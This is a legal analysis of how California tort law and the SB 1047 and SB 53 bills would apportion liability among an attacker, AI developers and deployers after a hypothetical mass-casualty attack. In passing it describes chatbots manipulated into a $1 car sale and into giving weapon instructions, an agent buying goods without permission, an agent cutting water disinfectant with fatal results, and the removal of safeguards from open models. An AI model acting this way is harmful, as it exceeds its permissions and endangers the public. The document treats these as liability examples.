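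In *DaFonte v. Up-Right, Inc.* (1992), a grape harvester caught the arm of a 15-year-old on his second day at work. The jury put 45% of the fault on his employer, whom he couldn't sue because of the workers' compensation system. The California Supreme Court held that the harvester's manufacturer did not owe the employer's 45% share of the boy's non-economic loss, so he could not recover $135,000 of it.

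### The sums in the invented case

| | Share of fault | Economic loss owed | Non-economic loss owed | Most the families can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 50% | $600 million | $900 million | $1.5 billion |
| Developer | 30% | $600 million | $270 million | $870 million |
| Deployer | 20% | $600 million | $180 million | $780 million |

The families can collect the $600 million only once. If both companies can pay, the families receive $1.05 billion, but not the attacker's $450 million share of the non-economic loss. If only the developer can pay, they receive $870 million and go without $630 million.

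The attacker owes the full damages because people who injure others intentionally get no reduction for other people's share of the fault. The California Supreme Court applied that rule in *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020) to a sheriff's deputy who had used unreasonable force on a man who later died. The jury found the deputy 20% responsible, but he owed the full $8 million in non-economic damages.

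A company that intentionally conceals a danger can also lose the reduction, as the California Court of Appeal held against a manufacturer in *Burch v. CertainTeed* (2019). The 60 families would struggle to use that case even if the developer had hidden its test results, because a fraud claim normally requires that the victim relied on the deception.

The closest precedent for dividing fault between a careless company and a violent criminal is the California Court of Appeal's *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991). A gunman attacked a man in the poorly lit car park of a San Diego bar that had no security guard. The jury assigned 75% of the fault to the gunman, 20% to the bar and 5% to the victim, so the bar owed $50,000 of the $250,000 non-economic loss. The court rejected the victim's argument that Proposition 51 shouldn't limit a business's liability when the other wrongdoer acted intentionally.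 It thought it absurd for the bar to pay more because the gunman's conduct was worse.

If a jury likewise assigned 75% of the fault in the invented case to the attacker, 15% to the developer and 10% to the deployer, the developer would owe $735 million. The developer could also try to blame people outside the lawsuit, such as whoever sold the attacker his materials. Every percentage point of fault that the jury moves from the developer to someone who can't pay costs the families $9 million.

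The victim in *Weidenfeller* also argued that the rule would weaken the incentive to take care. The court answered that careless businesses still owe all the economic loss. That may not be enough of an incentive here. In the larger-risk version of the invented case, the $20 million detection system was worth buying. But a developer that leaves it out faces a 2% chance of owing $870 million, or $17.4 million on average. Even if buying the system would protect it from all liability, a developer that cared only about damages would save money by not buying it. If it owed the full $1.5 billion, the average would be $30 million and it would buy the system.

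Under Proposition 51, families can also recover different shares of their losses. Suppose only the developer can pay. A family with the average losses, $10 million economic and $15 million non-economic, receives $14.5 million, or 58% of its loss. A retired person's family might have the same non-economic loss but only $500,000 of economic loss, and would receive $5 million, or 32%.

The California Supreme Court explained in *DaFonte* that a defendant that has paid more than its share can seek reimbursement from the others, and that the solvent defendants divide an insolvent one's share. The two companies' fault is in the ratio 30 to 20, so a developer that had paid the whole $600 million could recover $240 million from the deployer, without changing the total the families receive.

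### If the companies sold one defective product

The result can differ if the model is a product and the families sue under strict liability. Each company in the chain that supplies a defective product normally owes all the damages. In the California Court of Appeal's *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle Corp* (1997), a mountain bike's fork broke because of a bad weld, and the distributor wanted to shift most of the blame to the manufacturer. The court held that Proposition 51 doesn't apply when a defective product is the sole cause of the injury. The Court of Appeal followed that decision in *Bostick v. Flex Equipment Co* (2007).

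The invented case has another cause, the attacker, so Proposition 51 still applies. The *Wimberly* court said in a footnote that it would treat the companies in the chain "as a single unit" when dividing fault with someone outside it. If that approach applies here, the developer and deployer would have a joint share of 50%, and either could owe $600 million plus $450 million, or $1.05 billion.

That footnote is weak authority because the court didn't need it to decide the case. *Romine v. Johnson Controls, Inc* (2014), from the California Court of Appeal, also supports the opposite view. A speeding driver set off a chain of collisions, and Jaklin Romine's seat collapsed, leaving her quadriplegic. The jury divided the fault between the driver and the companies responsible for the seat. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial on how to divide the fault because those companies should have been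 allowed to blame Nissan, which made the vehicle. It drew on asbestos cases such as its own *Arena v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1998), where several products had contributed to the illness.

The families' best argument for $1.05 billion would be that there was a single defect, the missing detection system, which the deployer passed on. If the deployer's own software was also defective, *Romine* supports separate shares and a limit of $870 million for the developer. If both companies can pay, the families receive $1.05 billion either way, so the dispute matters to them only if one company can't.

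It could matter much more to a careful deployer. Under strict liability, a company that merely resold the defective model could owe the families the full $1.05 billion and then have to seek reimbursement from the developer. A consultant who only gave advice would be safer, because *Romine* held that an engineering firm that had helped design the seat, but hadn't made or sold it, was liable only if it had been careless.

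### What a deployer has to do

In negligence, a deployer is responsible for the parts of the system it controls, including the tools it connects to the model. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a Chevrolet dealership that put a barely customised ChatGPT-based assistant on its website in 2023. A user manipulated it into agreeing to sell a vehicle worth about $70,000 for $1. A deployer that connected an equally unrestricted model to laboratory equipment would struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

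A small deployer probably doesn't have to repeat the developer's tests for biological weapons risks, which it may not have the staff to run. It can rely on the developer's results unless it has a reason to doubt them, but it should test whatever it has changed. If the developer trained the model to refuse certain questions and the deployer instructs it never to turn a customer away, the original tests show little about the combined system. They also show little about the system after the developer replaces the model with a new version.

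Supervising customers may be the deployer's most important job in a misuse case. The developer might see thousands of requests from one business account, while the deployer can see that one customer has been asking about poisons for six weeks. If the contract between them or the system's design stops the developer from linking those requests to one person, the jury has good reason to give the deployer a larger share of the loss.

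Because AB 316 bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, the law firm Baker Botts suggests that businesses may need records of their tests, the system's performance, human oversight and model updates to prove they took care. The same records could be used against a deployer if they show it ignored warnings.

### Can an AI agent be treated like an employee?

Suppose a water company tells an AI agent to cut water treatment costs. The agent reduces the disinfectant, and people die. Under ordinary negligence law, their families must prove that the company was careless in setting up or supervising the agent.

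They wouldn't have to prove that if courts treated the agent as an employee. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it supervised them properly. Ramakrishnan notes that several scholars would apply this rule to the users and developers of AI systems, but he identifies serious problems with this approach.

One question is what counts as the agent's work. Reducing the disinfectant would count, because the agent was trying to cut costs as instructed. In Ramakrishnan's contrasting example, an agent sent to buy party supplies defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. An employer generally isn't liable when an employee pursues an independent purpose, so the stranger might have no claim against the agent's user.

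The court would also have to decide whether the agent had behaved wrongly. Ramakrishnan thinks a system that pursues goals can have intentions in the relevant sense, so this is fairly easy if the agent hires a hitman. Carelessness is much harder to judge. A court could compare a medical model's error rate with that of competent doctors, but the comparison is circular if most of those doctors use the same model. For an agent that does many kinds of work, there may be no sensible comparison.

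The model's behaviour can also be a poor guide to whether the developer should pay. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user obtains instructions for a chemical weapon by persuading the model that the weapon is for defence. A reasonable person might have believed the story, but the developer could still have been careless in failing to monitor the user. A court that considered only the model's behaviour would overlook that carelessness.

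Ramakrishnan does see one real advantage in vicarious liability, which could help someone defrauded by an agent even though negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss. That advantage largely disappears when people die, and the families in the water case would benefit mainly because they would not have to prove that the company itself was careless.

California courts would have to extend existing law to treat an AI agent as an employee or legal agent, because those are people or organisations, not software. More simply, a court could treat the AI agent's work as the water company's own operation and ask whether the company had run it carefully. The tribunal in the Air Canada case similarly held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot wrote, without treating the chatbot as an employee. If a court did adopt the employee comparison, the company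 would probably also take on the AI agent's percentage of fault, as an employer does with a human employee.

People who use agents could also be at fault. In February 2025, according to Haykel, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without permission. The reporter had logged the agent into his grocery account, and OpenAI's safeguard against unauthorised purchases had failed. If an agent with similar access caused a disaster, the jury would have to compare the user's decision to grant that access with the developer's failure to make the safeguard work.

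### Can the developer say it only supplied a part?

A developer that sells a deployer access to its model may argue that it supplied a component and the deployer made the finished product. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer generally isn't liable for harm caused by someone else's product. The family of a sailor who died of an asbestos-related cancer had sued companies that made valves and pumps for warships, but the asbestos that harmed him came from other companies' products.

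A related rule protects the maker of a sound part that another company builds into a dangerous product. But a part's maker is liable if the part itself is defective and causes the injury (Chase, 2013, *Looking for component part liability in defective products*).

The rule exists because a company that sells the same part to thousands of businesses can't be an expert in everything they build. That reason fits general-purpose models quite well. In *Romine*, the rule didn't protect the seat manufacturer because the company had made the seat for one particular vehicle. A model used by both florists and hospitals is closer to a standard part, although the California Supreme Court hasn't decided whether the rule covers only standard parts.

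This would help a developer whose sound model was used in a badly designed system for controlling a chemical plant. It would help much less in the invented case, where the families say the model came without a safeguard that every deployer needed.

The developer might also argue that the deployer already understood the danger. In *Webb v. Special Electric Co.* (2016), a company had supplied asbestos to the manufacturer Johns-Manville, which knew a great deal about asbestos, and a worker who handled the finished pipes became ill. The California Supreme Court held that a supplier can leave warning the eventual users to the buyer if it has warned the buyer or knows that the buyer is aware of the danger. The supplier must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to pass the warning on. Special Electric lost because it hadn't proved that it relied on Johns-Manville to do so.

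The 60 families wouldn't rely on a claim about missing warnings, so that defence would have little effect on their case. But a developer that had told the deployer in writing to screen customers for a specific danger could cite that instruction to argue for a smaller share of the fault. If the jury shifted ten percentage points of fault from the developer to the deployer, the most the developer could owe would fall from $870 million to $780 million. If the deployer had no money, the families would lose that $90 million.

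### What contracts can change

The companies can use an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, to agree in advance who will bear a loss. Suppose a deployer with only $50 million has promised to indemnify the developer for claims arising from the deployer's chatbot. If the developer pays the families $870 million, it can recover at most $50 million from the deployer. The indemnity could even leave the families worse off, because the developer may compete with them for the deployer's money.

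Contracts also commonly cap what one company can claim from another. Suppose the deployer pays the full $600 million of economic loss. Given their shares of fault, it could normally recover $360 million from the developer. But if the contract limits these claims to the $2 million in fees the deployer paid last year, the deployer could be left with $598 million of the loss. California courts generally enforce such limits between businesses for ordinary carelessness, but not for fraud or deliberate injury.

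None of this binds the families, because they never agreed to it. The developer can't reduce their claim by showing that the attacker accepted terms forbidding weapons research. Those terms may help the families, since they show that the developer expected some users to attempt such research, but they help the developer mainly if it enforced them, for example by closing the accounts of people who broke them.

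Hyperdimensional would give contracts a larger role. AI systems would negotiate terms for each use, so a florist might get more generous protection than a hospital. The contracts could also compensate injured outsiders, meaning people who are not parties to them. In return, developers would get a shield against tort claims. Taking away outsiders' right to sue would require a change in the law. Hyperdimensional accepts that the scheme would not be well suited to a catastrophe such as an accidental pandemic.

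## Does releasing a model's weights openly change who is liable?

Suppose the developer in the invented case had published its model's weights instead of selling access through an API. The attacker downloads a copy, retrains it until it stops refusing to answer his questions, and runs it on his own computer, so there is no deployer.

Without an API, the developer could not have monitored the attacker or cut off his access. The $20 million detection system would not have helped, because it works only on requests that reach the developer's own computers. The families would lose their best argument from the closed version, along with any claim that the company knew about the attacker and kept quiet. They would have to argue that publishing the weights was itself careless.

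Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) prefer the term "open spectrum AI" in *Untangling AI Openness* because openness is a matter of degree. Some developers publish their training data and code as well as the weights, but the weights matter most for liability.

### The case that publishing was careless

Ramakrishnan thinks the ordinary duty of care applies to an open release unless a court makes an exception for policy reasons. The families would say that the developer knew how easily people could remove the safeguards and that it could never take the model back.

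An open releaser may not know how capable its model could become when it publishes the weights. A little retraining or some added software can make a model much better at a task, and people may discover the best methods only after the release. The releaser can't react to such a discovery as the developer of a closed model can, so it has a stronger reason to be cautious beforehand. It could test a copy with the safeguards removed, leave dangerous material out of the training data, or give the model to a small group first. The victims' families would ask whether it did any of this.

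Recent research supports part of their argument. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which Ramakrishnan cites, Dombrowski and colleagues removed the safeguards from open models and found that this exposed more dangerous ability in the larger ones. Other researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive retraining, but Ramakrishnan says they haven't yet succeeded.

Closed models can be misused too. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the best-protected models had become harder to misuse for some kinds of request, but it had found weaknesses in every system it tested. The families should therefore compare the open model with a closed one that has imperfect safeguards.

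### Blaming whoever altered the model

The developer would argue that someone else made the model dangerous. Another person's foreseeable crime doesn't cut off the developer's liability, so the strength of this defense depends largely on how the attacker altered the model. If the attacker only removed the refusals, the dangerous ability was already in the published weights. If the attacker trained the model on a large collection of weapons research that the developer never had, the attacker added much of the danger.

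Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that supplies its model's weights to a university, which carelessly retrains the model to diagnose rare diseases. He would not hold the developer liable for the resulting misdiagnosis unless it had some reason to expect carelessness. That seems right, but the developer in his example chose one apparently competent recipient. A developer that publishes weights openly lets anyone download them, and it can be fairly sure that some of those people will be careless or malicious.

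A modifier who strips out the safeguards and republishes the model also creates a danger, and owes a duty of care for it. Suppose the attacker used such a copy and the jury assigned 50% of the fault to him, 30% to the modifier and 20% to the developer. Under Proposition 51, the developer would owe at most $780 million. If the modifier was an anonymous hobbyist, the families would probably never collect the modifier's $270 million share of the non-economic loss.

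### Does it matter that the model was free?

Open release can affect whether products liability applies. According to Ramakrishnan, products liability law does not cover an open release if the developer had no commercial motive, but it may cover one if the developer gave the model away to sell something else. A chip maker, for instance, might publish a model because people will need chips to run it. Victims' families might then have a products claim against the chip maker but not against a university that published an identical model, so their rights could depend on the business strategy of a company they had never dealt with.

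Negligence law has no such requirement. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares special treatment for open-source AI to charitable immunity, a doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits in California until the state's Supreme Court abolished it in 1951. Choi accepts that donating a model to the public can be generous and useful, but argues that donors should still take care. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, also opposes an exemption based on openness.

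A court should still consider the benefits of publishing weights. Independent researchers often need them to study how a model works inside, and open models can stop a few large companies from controlling the technology. Publishing a model that is good at hacking might improve security if it helps defenders more than attackers, although Ramakrishnan treats that as an open question. Because the developer receives little of this value itself, it may publish too little if it has to pay for all the harm. This is one of Ramakrishnan's main objections to strict liability.

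AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that reforms focused on model safeguards would discourage the development of the most capable open models. It lists California among the states that have tried to codify or expand developers' liability for misuse or modification. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set rules for altered models.

### What if a similar model was already available?

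A developer can also argue that its release added little risk because attackers could have used another open model. This argument has become more important as more models gain dangerous abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that Chinese open models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within 18 months, according to a Semafor report that Ramakrishnan quotes.

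The Hand formula can account for the alternatives and the benefits. The table compares publishing the weights with offering the model only through an API, using invented probabilities and the same $1.5 billion loss.

| | No similar open model | Similar open model available |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack if the developer publishes | 3% | 3% |
| Chance if it offers only an API | 0.5% | 2.8% |
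| Expected loss avoided by not publishing | $37.5 million | $3 million |
| Benefit the public would lose | $20 million | $20 million |
| Careless to publish? | Yes | No |

The last column unfairly favors the developer because it lowers the risk to account for the similar model already available, but doesn't lower the benefit. Researchers and small businesses also gain less from a new model if they can already use a similar one. If the extra benefit were only $2 million, publishing would be careless after all.

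The benefit of open release also depends on the developer's alternatives. If it could have given trusted researchers the weights and everyone else an API, the public would lose only what that arrangement couldn't provide. A judge might still think juries are bad at this kind of comparison and exempt open releases from the duty of care. Courts have done something similar for car dealers, who don't have to check that their customers have driving licences. Ramakrishnan expects judges to need some limits of this kind for general-purpose models but rejects a complete exemption for misuse.

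Even if releasing the weights was careless, the families must prove that the release caused the harm, and the developer has no logs of the attacker's use of the model. The families may have all the evidence they need if the police find the altered copy and the conversations on the attacker's computer, but not if he wiped it.

### The drug company that hadn't made the drug

The closest California precedent is probably the Supreme Court of California's decision in *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017). In 2007 a pregnant woman took terbutaline, a generic drug, to prevent premature labour. Doctors later diagnosed her twins with autism. The twins sued Novartis, alleging that the drug had harmed their developing brains and that its label should have mentioned the risk. Novartis had made the brand-name version but not the pills their mother took, and it had sold its rights to the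 drug in 2001.

Federal law required generic manufacturers to copy the brand-name label exactly, and only the brand-name company could strengthen the warning without waiting for the regulator's approval. The court held that the brand-name company therefore also owed a duty of care to patients who took the generic version. It also held, 4–3, that selling the rights to the drug did not automatically end Novartis's liability for a label that was already inadequate. The case was at an early stage, so the court didn't decide whether the label had caused the injuries.

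Parts of the Supreme Court of California's reasoning would help the 60 families. Novartis earned nothing from the generic pills, but the court didn't consider that a defence. The court also looked at the period when Novartis still controlled the label, and an AI developer likewise has full control of its weights until it publishes them. Novartis couldn't escape merely because the next owner should have corrected the label. The court said it had never excused a company's negligence because "someone else should have picked up the slack". A developer that skipped its safety tests could expect the same answer if it blamed modifiers for not running them.

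The comparison fails, however, because control was central to the decision. Generic manufacturers had to repeat Novartis's label, whereas anyone who downloads a model can change it. The court said a brand-name company would not be liable if the generic company had made the drug badly or failed to copy the label. Someone who removes a model's safeguards looks more like a generic company that made one of those mistakes.

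The burden also differs. Novartis already had to keep its label accurate, so protecting patients who took the generic version required no extra work. An AI developer might be able to protect strangers only by withholding the model's weights. Novartis also had a patent monopoly in return for its responsibilities, while a developer that publishes its weights gives up much of its control over who profits from them.

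The precedent fits better when the complaint is about what the developer wrote. Suppose a developer publishes a claim that its model is reliable on drug doses, although its own tests showed otherwise. A hospital trusts the claim, uses a downloaded copy, and patients die. In an earlier case that the Supreme Court of California discussed, a school district gave a former employee a misleading reference, and he allegedly molested a pupil at his next school. The district could be liable to the pupil even though she never saw the reference. The hospital's patients could make a similar argument. The 60 families couldn't, because the attacker didn't choose the model after reading that it was safe.

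Citeline's *Brand-Name Drug Makers' Duty To Warn Extends After Product Sale* reports that the dissenting justices warned that companies would face "liability in perpetuity". This worry is greater for published weights, since people may still be running copies long after the developer has forgotten about the model. But the developer of an old model would often have a good defence on the facts, because by then an attacker could choose from many better models.

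### Why the licence doesn't protect the developer from strangers

Open-weight licences often offer the model "as is" and disclaim liability, and some forbid uses such as weapons development. Hyperdimensional explains that software disclaimers are still mostly enforceable against the people who accept them, although courts stopped enforcing similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago.

Neither a licence nor an API contract binds the victims of the attack. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and that this duty does not come from a contract.

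The disclaimer could matter if one of the victims had downloaded the model. In California, a waiver signed by someone who later dies can also defeat their relatives' wrongful-death claim. The disclaimer could also limit what a business that built a product on the model can recover from the developer, as a liability cap in an API contract could.

### Hosts and volunteers

A website that only hosts weights for download has a better defence than the developer. It didn't train the model and may host too many models to test each one. The families would have a stronger claim if someone had told the host that a particular copy was designed to help with weapons and it left the copy up. The host might also have federal immunity for material that other people upload.

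Endorsing a model increases a host's risk of liability. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), which the Supreme Court of California discussed in *Novartis*, a woman was injured by shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval and sued the publisher. The Court of Appeal allowed her claim for negligent misrepresentation but not her strict liability claim. A host that gave a model a safety badge without checking it could face a similar negligence claim from a business that relied on the badge. This would do little for the 60 families, because an attacker wouldn't be relying on the badge.

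By contrast, a company that runs an open model on its own servers for customers can screen requests and close accounts, much like the developer of a closed model. The victims' families could argue that it should have done so.

Volunteers get no general exemption either, but few of them are likely to be liable. Someone who fixed a bug in the training code had no reason to foresee a mass-casualty attack, and the attack would probably have happened without the fix. It would be harder to defend a volunteer who wrote the program that removed the safeguards and advertised it for that purpose. A 1997 federal law protects many volunteers at nonprofit organisations from claims of ordinary negligence. It doesn't protect the organisation itself, or someone who posts a model independently rather than as a volunteer for an organisation.

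### Suing a developer in China

Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models. California's negligence rules could apply to one of these companies if its model contributed to an attack in California, but the victims' families would first need a court with personal jurisdiction, which means power over the company. For a court to have that power over a company based elsewhere, the company must normally have directed some activity at the state, and the lawsuit must be connected to that activity.

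Putting weights on a website that anyone can visit may not be enough to give a California court jurisdiction over the developer. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a worker injured in New Jersey couldn't sue a British manufacturer there, even though its distributor had tried to sell the machines throughout the United States. *Ford Motor v. Montana* (2021) is more helpful to the families. Ford had to defend a lawsuit in Montana because it sold the same type of car there, even though it had first sold the crashed car in another state. If the Chinese developer also sold Californians access to the same model through an app or an API, the families could argue that their case was similar. A developer that only published the weights would have a much better chance of getting the case dismissed.

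The families would also have to send the legal papers through a Chinese government office, which can take more than a year, because China doesn't accept them by post under the Hague Service Convention. Serving them on an American subsidiary may be quicker. Evidence would also be hard to get, because Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval.

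If the developer ignored the lawsuit, the court could rule against it by default, but the families would still have to collect the money. They could pursue any assets it had in the United States. No treaty requires Chinese courts to enforce American judgments, though a court in Wuhan enforced one from Los Angeles in 2017, in a dispute between individuals over a sale of shares. A $1.5 billion judgment against one of China's leading AI companies would be much harder to enforce.

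In practice, the families would look for an American company that had modified the model or run it for the attacker. An American business that offers a Chinese model to the public should therefore expect to be the main defendant if an attacker uses it, and it may have no other defendant to share the damages with. If the attacker instead downloaded the weights himself, there may be no American company to sue.

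## Do California's AI safety laws add to the liability that already existed?

California's legislature has passed two bills aimed at AI disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a much weaker bill, SB 53, a year later. Neither bill included a new right to sue for people like the 60 families. SB 1047 would have let the state sue a careless developer before anyone died. SB 53 makes developers publish their safety plans and report some incidents, and the families could use that material in an ordinary negligence claim.

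### What SB 1047 would have required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered only very large models. Training had to take more than 10^26 calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million at market prices. The developer of such a model had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
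- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a person who did the same would be committing a crime that requires at least gross negligence
- other grave harm of comparable severity

The bill didn't say how many deaths counted as "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than a covered model. A developer therefore couldn't have relied on this exclusion by showing that a rival's covered model would have given the same help, though that argument might defeat a negligence claim.

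Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan explaining how it would test for critical harm. Before release, it would have had to run the tests, keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Companies that rent out computing power would also have had duties, such as identifying any customer who bought enough to train a covered model.

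A court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care could consider the quality of its safety plan, whether it had followed the plan, how the plan compared with competitors' plans, and how thoroughly it had investigated the risks. Lawyers in an ordinary negligence case would argue about much the same things.

### Who would have answered for an altered model?

Under SB 1047, a company that retrained a covered model would have become the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and spent more than $10 million on them. If someone altered the model less than that, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent the altered copy from causing or enabling critical harm. In the open-weight version of the invented case, the attacker downloads the model and retrains it cheaply, so the duty would have stayed with the company that published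 the weights.

That seems to have been the intention, but the bill's definition of an altered copy covered retraining that used no more than 3 × 10^25 calculations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, it left out cheap retraining, which is what an attacker would be most likely to do. A judge would probably have treated this as a drafting mistake, because the bill also told developers to test whether people could make a model dangerous by altering it.

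Critics of the bill feared that no open-weight developer could comply. The more serious obstacle was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If anyone could remove a model's safeguards, its developer would have had to show that the model was acceptably safe without them, or that the remaining risk was reasonable. The duty to be able to shut a model down was not an obstacle, because it applied only to copies the developer controlled.

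### Did the state have to wait for a disaster?

Developers could face liability under SB 1047 without a mass-casualty event, although the bill is commonly described as requiring one. The attorney general could seek a penalty if a violation caused a single death, an injury or damage to property, or if it posed an imminent risk to public safety. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a developer to comply, even without any harm or imminent risk.

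The bill's maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for a later violation. If the developer in the invented case had spent $200 million on computing power, it could have owed up to $20 million for a first violation and up to $60 million for a later one. Penalties would have gone into a state enforcement fund. The attorney general could also have claimed damages, including punitive damages, but the bill didn't specify whose losses they would cover or whether victims would receive the money.

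These penalties might not have changed the developer's decision about the $20 million detection system. Leaving out the system costs the developer an average of $17.4 million in damages. A 2% chance of owing a $20 million penalty after an attack adds $400,000, for a total of $17.8 million, which is still less than the system's price. If the state was certain to collect the full penalty even without an attack, leaving out the system would cost $37.4 million and the developer would buy it. But the state might not be able to collect before an attack, because a court might not consider a 2% chance of one "imminent". The attorney general's power to ask for a court order could therefore have been more useful than the penalty.

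### Was this new liability?

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 were each partly right about how much liability it would add. Supporters said it would add little because tort law already required developers to take reasonable care, while opponents feared a large new liability, especially for open models.

The bill's standard was already familiar. The families would have had no claim under the bill, but another clause preserved existing rights to sue, so they could still have brought a negligence claim. The bill did, however, give the state new powers. A negligence suit normally requires that someone has been injured, whereas the attorney general could have acted on a missing audit.

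SB 1047 would also have settled a question that negligence law leaves open, by clearly requiring the original developer to consider what other people might do with altered copies of its model. Without the bill, a California judge might exempt open releases from the duty of care for policy reasons, or might decide that whoever altered the model should bear the loss. An open-weight developer that hoped to win on either ground had good reason to oppose the bill, even if a supporter could fairly say that the duty probably existed already.

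Two further provisions went beyond ordinary tort law. The bill would have barred developers from using contracts to pass their liability under it to customers, so a developer couldn't have made a small deployer promise to cover its penalties. It would also have let courts hold related companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying.

Gabriel Weil objected that the bill punished missed precautions rather than the harm itself. The penalty rules support this. A developer that had taken reasonable care would have owed nothing under the bill, even if it had accidentally killed thousands of people. A careless developer's maximum penalty depended on its computing costs, so it was the same $20 million for one death as for 60. The claim for damages might have made up some of the difference, but only against a developer that had broken the rules.

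Newsom gave other reasons for his veto in a message that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes at length. He thought that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, and that it wasn't based on evidence about how AI was developing. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

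His point about smaller models was good. The point about high-risk settings makes sense for a malfunction in a hospital or power station, but much less for misuse, because an attacker can get help with a weapon from an ordinary chatbot at home.

### What SB 53 requires instead

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations as SB 1047, so it has the weakness that Newsom identified in the earlier bill. A developer that trains an equally dangerous model with less computing power falls outside the law. The legislature acknowledged that smaller models might need further legislation.

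The main duties apply to companies that have trained or started to train such a model and that, together with related companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". They must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

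A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

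The hypothetical attack therefore qualifies if the attacker used poison gas, but not if he shot the same 60 people with a rifle, however much the chatbot helped him. The Tumbler Ridge shooting falls outside the definition because the attacker used a gun and because there were fewer than 50 victims.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
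| Rules for altered models | Original developer responsible unless the retraining was extensive | None |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt | Within 15 days, usually only if someone was hurt |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Who can sue for a penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general |
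| New claim for victims | No | No |

The committee's analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and lists the amendments that weakened it. An earlier version would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million and required audits starting in 2030.

In the invented case, the penalty is too small to make installing the detection system cheaper than leaving it out. Suppose the developer had promised in its framework to install the system, and the attorney general was certain to win the full $1 million if it didn't. Leaving it out would then cost the developer an average of $18.4 million, still less than the system's $20 million price. Companies below the revenue threshold have some reporting duties, but the penalty section doesn't apply to them.

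SB 53 also protects employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. An employee who revealed that a manager had refused to buy the detection system could become the families' best witness. But the law protects only staff whose job is to deal with the risk of serious safety incidents, and it doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or victims' lawyers. Late changes removed contractors, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the amendments that narrowed the group.

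SB 53 would probably not protect an OpenAI reviewer who was worried about one potentially violent user, because the danger has to come from a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law might protect the reviewer instead.

### Can the families use SB 53?

Only the attorney general and whistleblowers can sue for a violation of SB 53 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). But the statute preserves other claims. Its duties add to those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law" (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer therefore can't defeat a negligence claim merely by showing that it published and followed a framework.

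The legislature also wrote that public safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This statement doesn't create a duty that a victim can enforce, but it would help the families if the developer asked a judge to exempt AI companies from the ordinary duty of care, because the legislature apparently assumed that they should be careful. The developer could answer that the legislature chose to require transparency and deliberately left out SB 1047's rule on reasonable care.

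### When breaking a statute counts as carelessness

Breaking a safety statute can help to prove negligence even if victims can't sue under the statute itself. Lawyers call this negligence per se. In California the rule is in section 669 of the Evidence Code, under which a court presumes that the defendant was careless if:

1. the defendant violated a statute or regulation
2. the violation caused the death or injury
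3. the statute was meant to prevent that kind of event
4. the victim belonged to the group the statute was meant to protect

The jury normally decides the first two points, and the judge decides the others. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person who wanted to obey the law would have done. The presumption replaces only the proof of carelessness, so the families would still need to establish that the developer owed them a duty.

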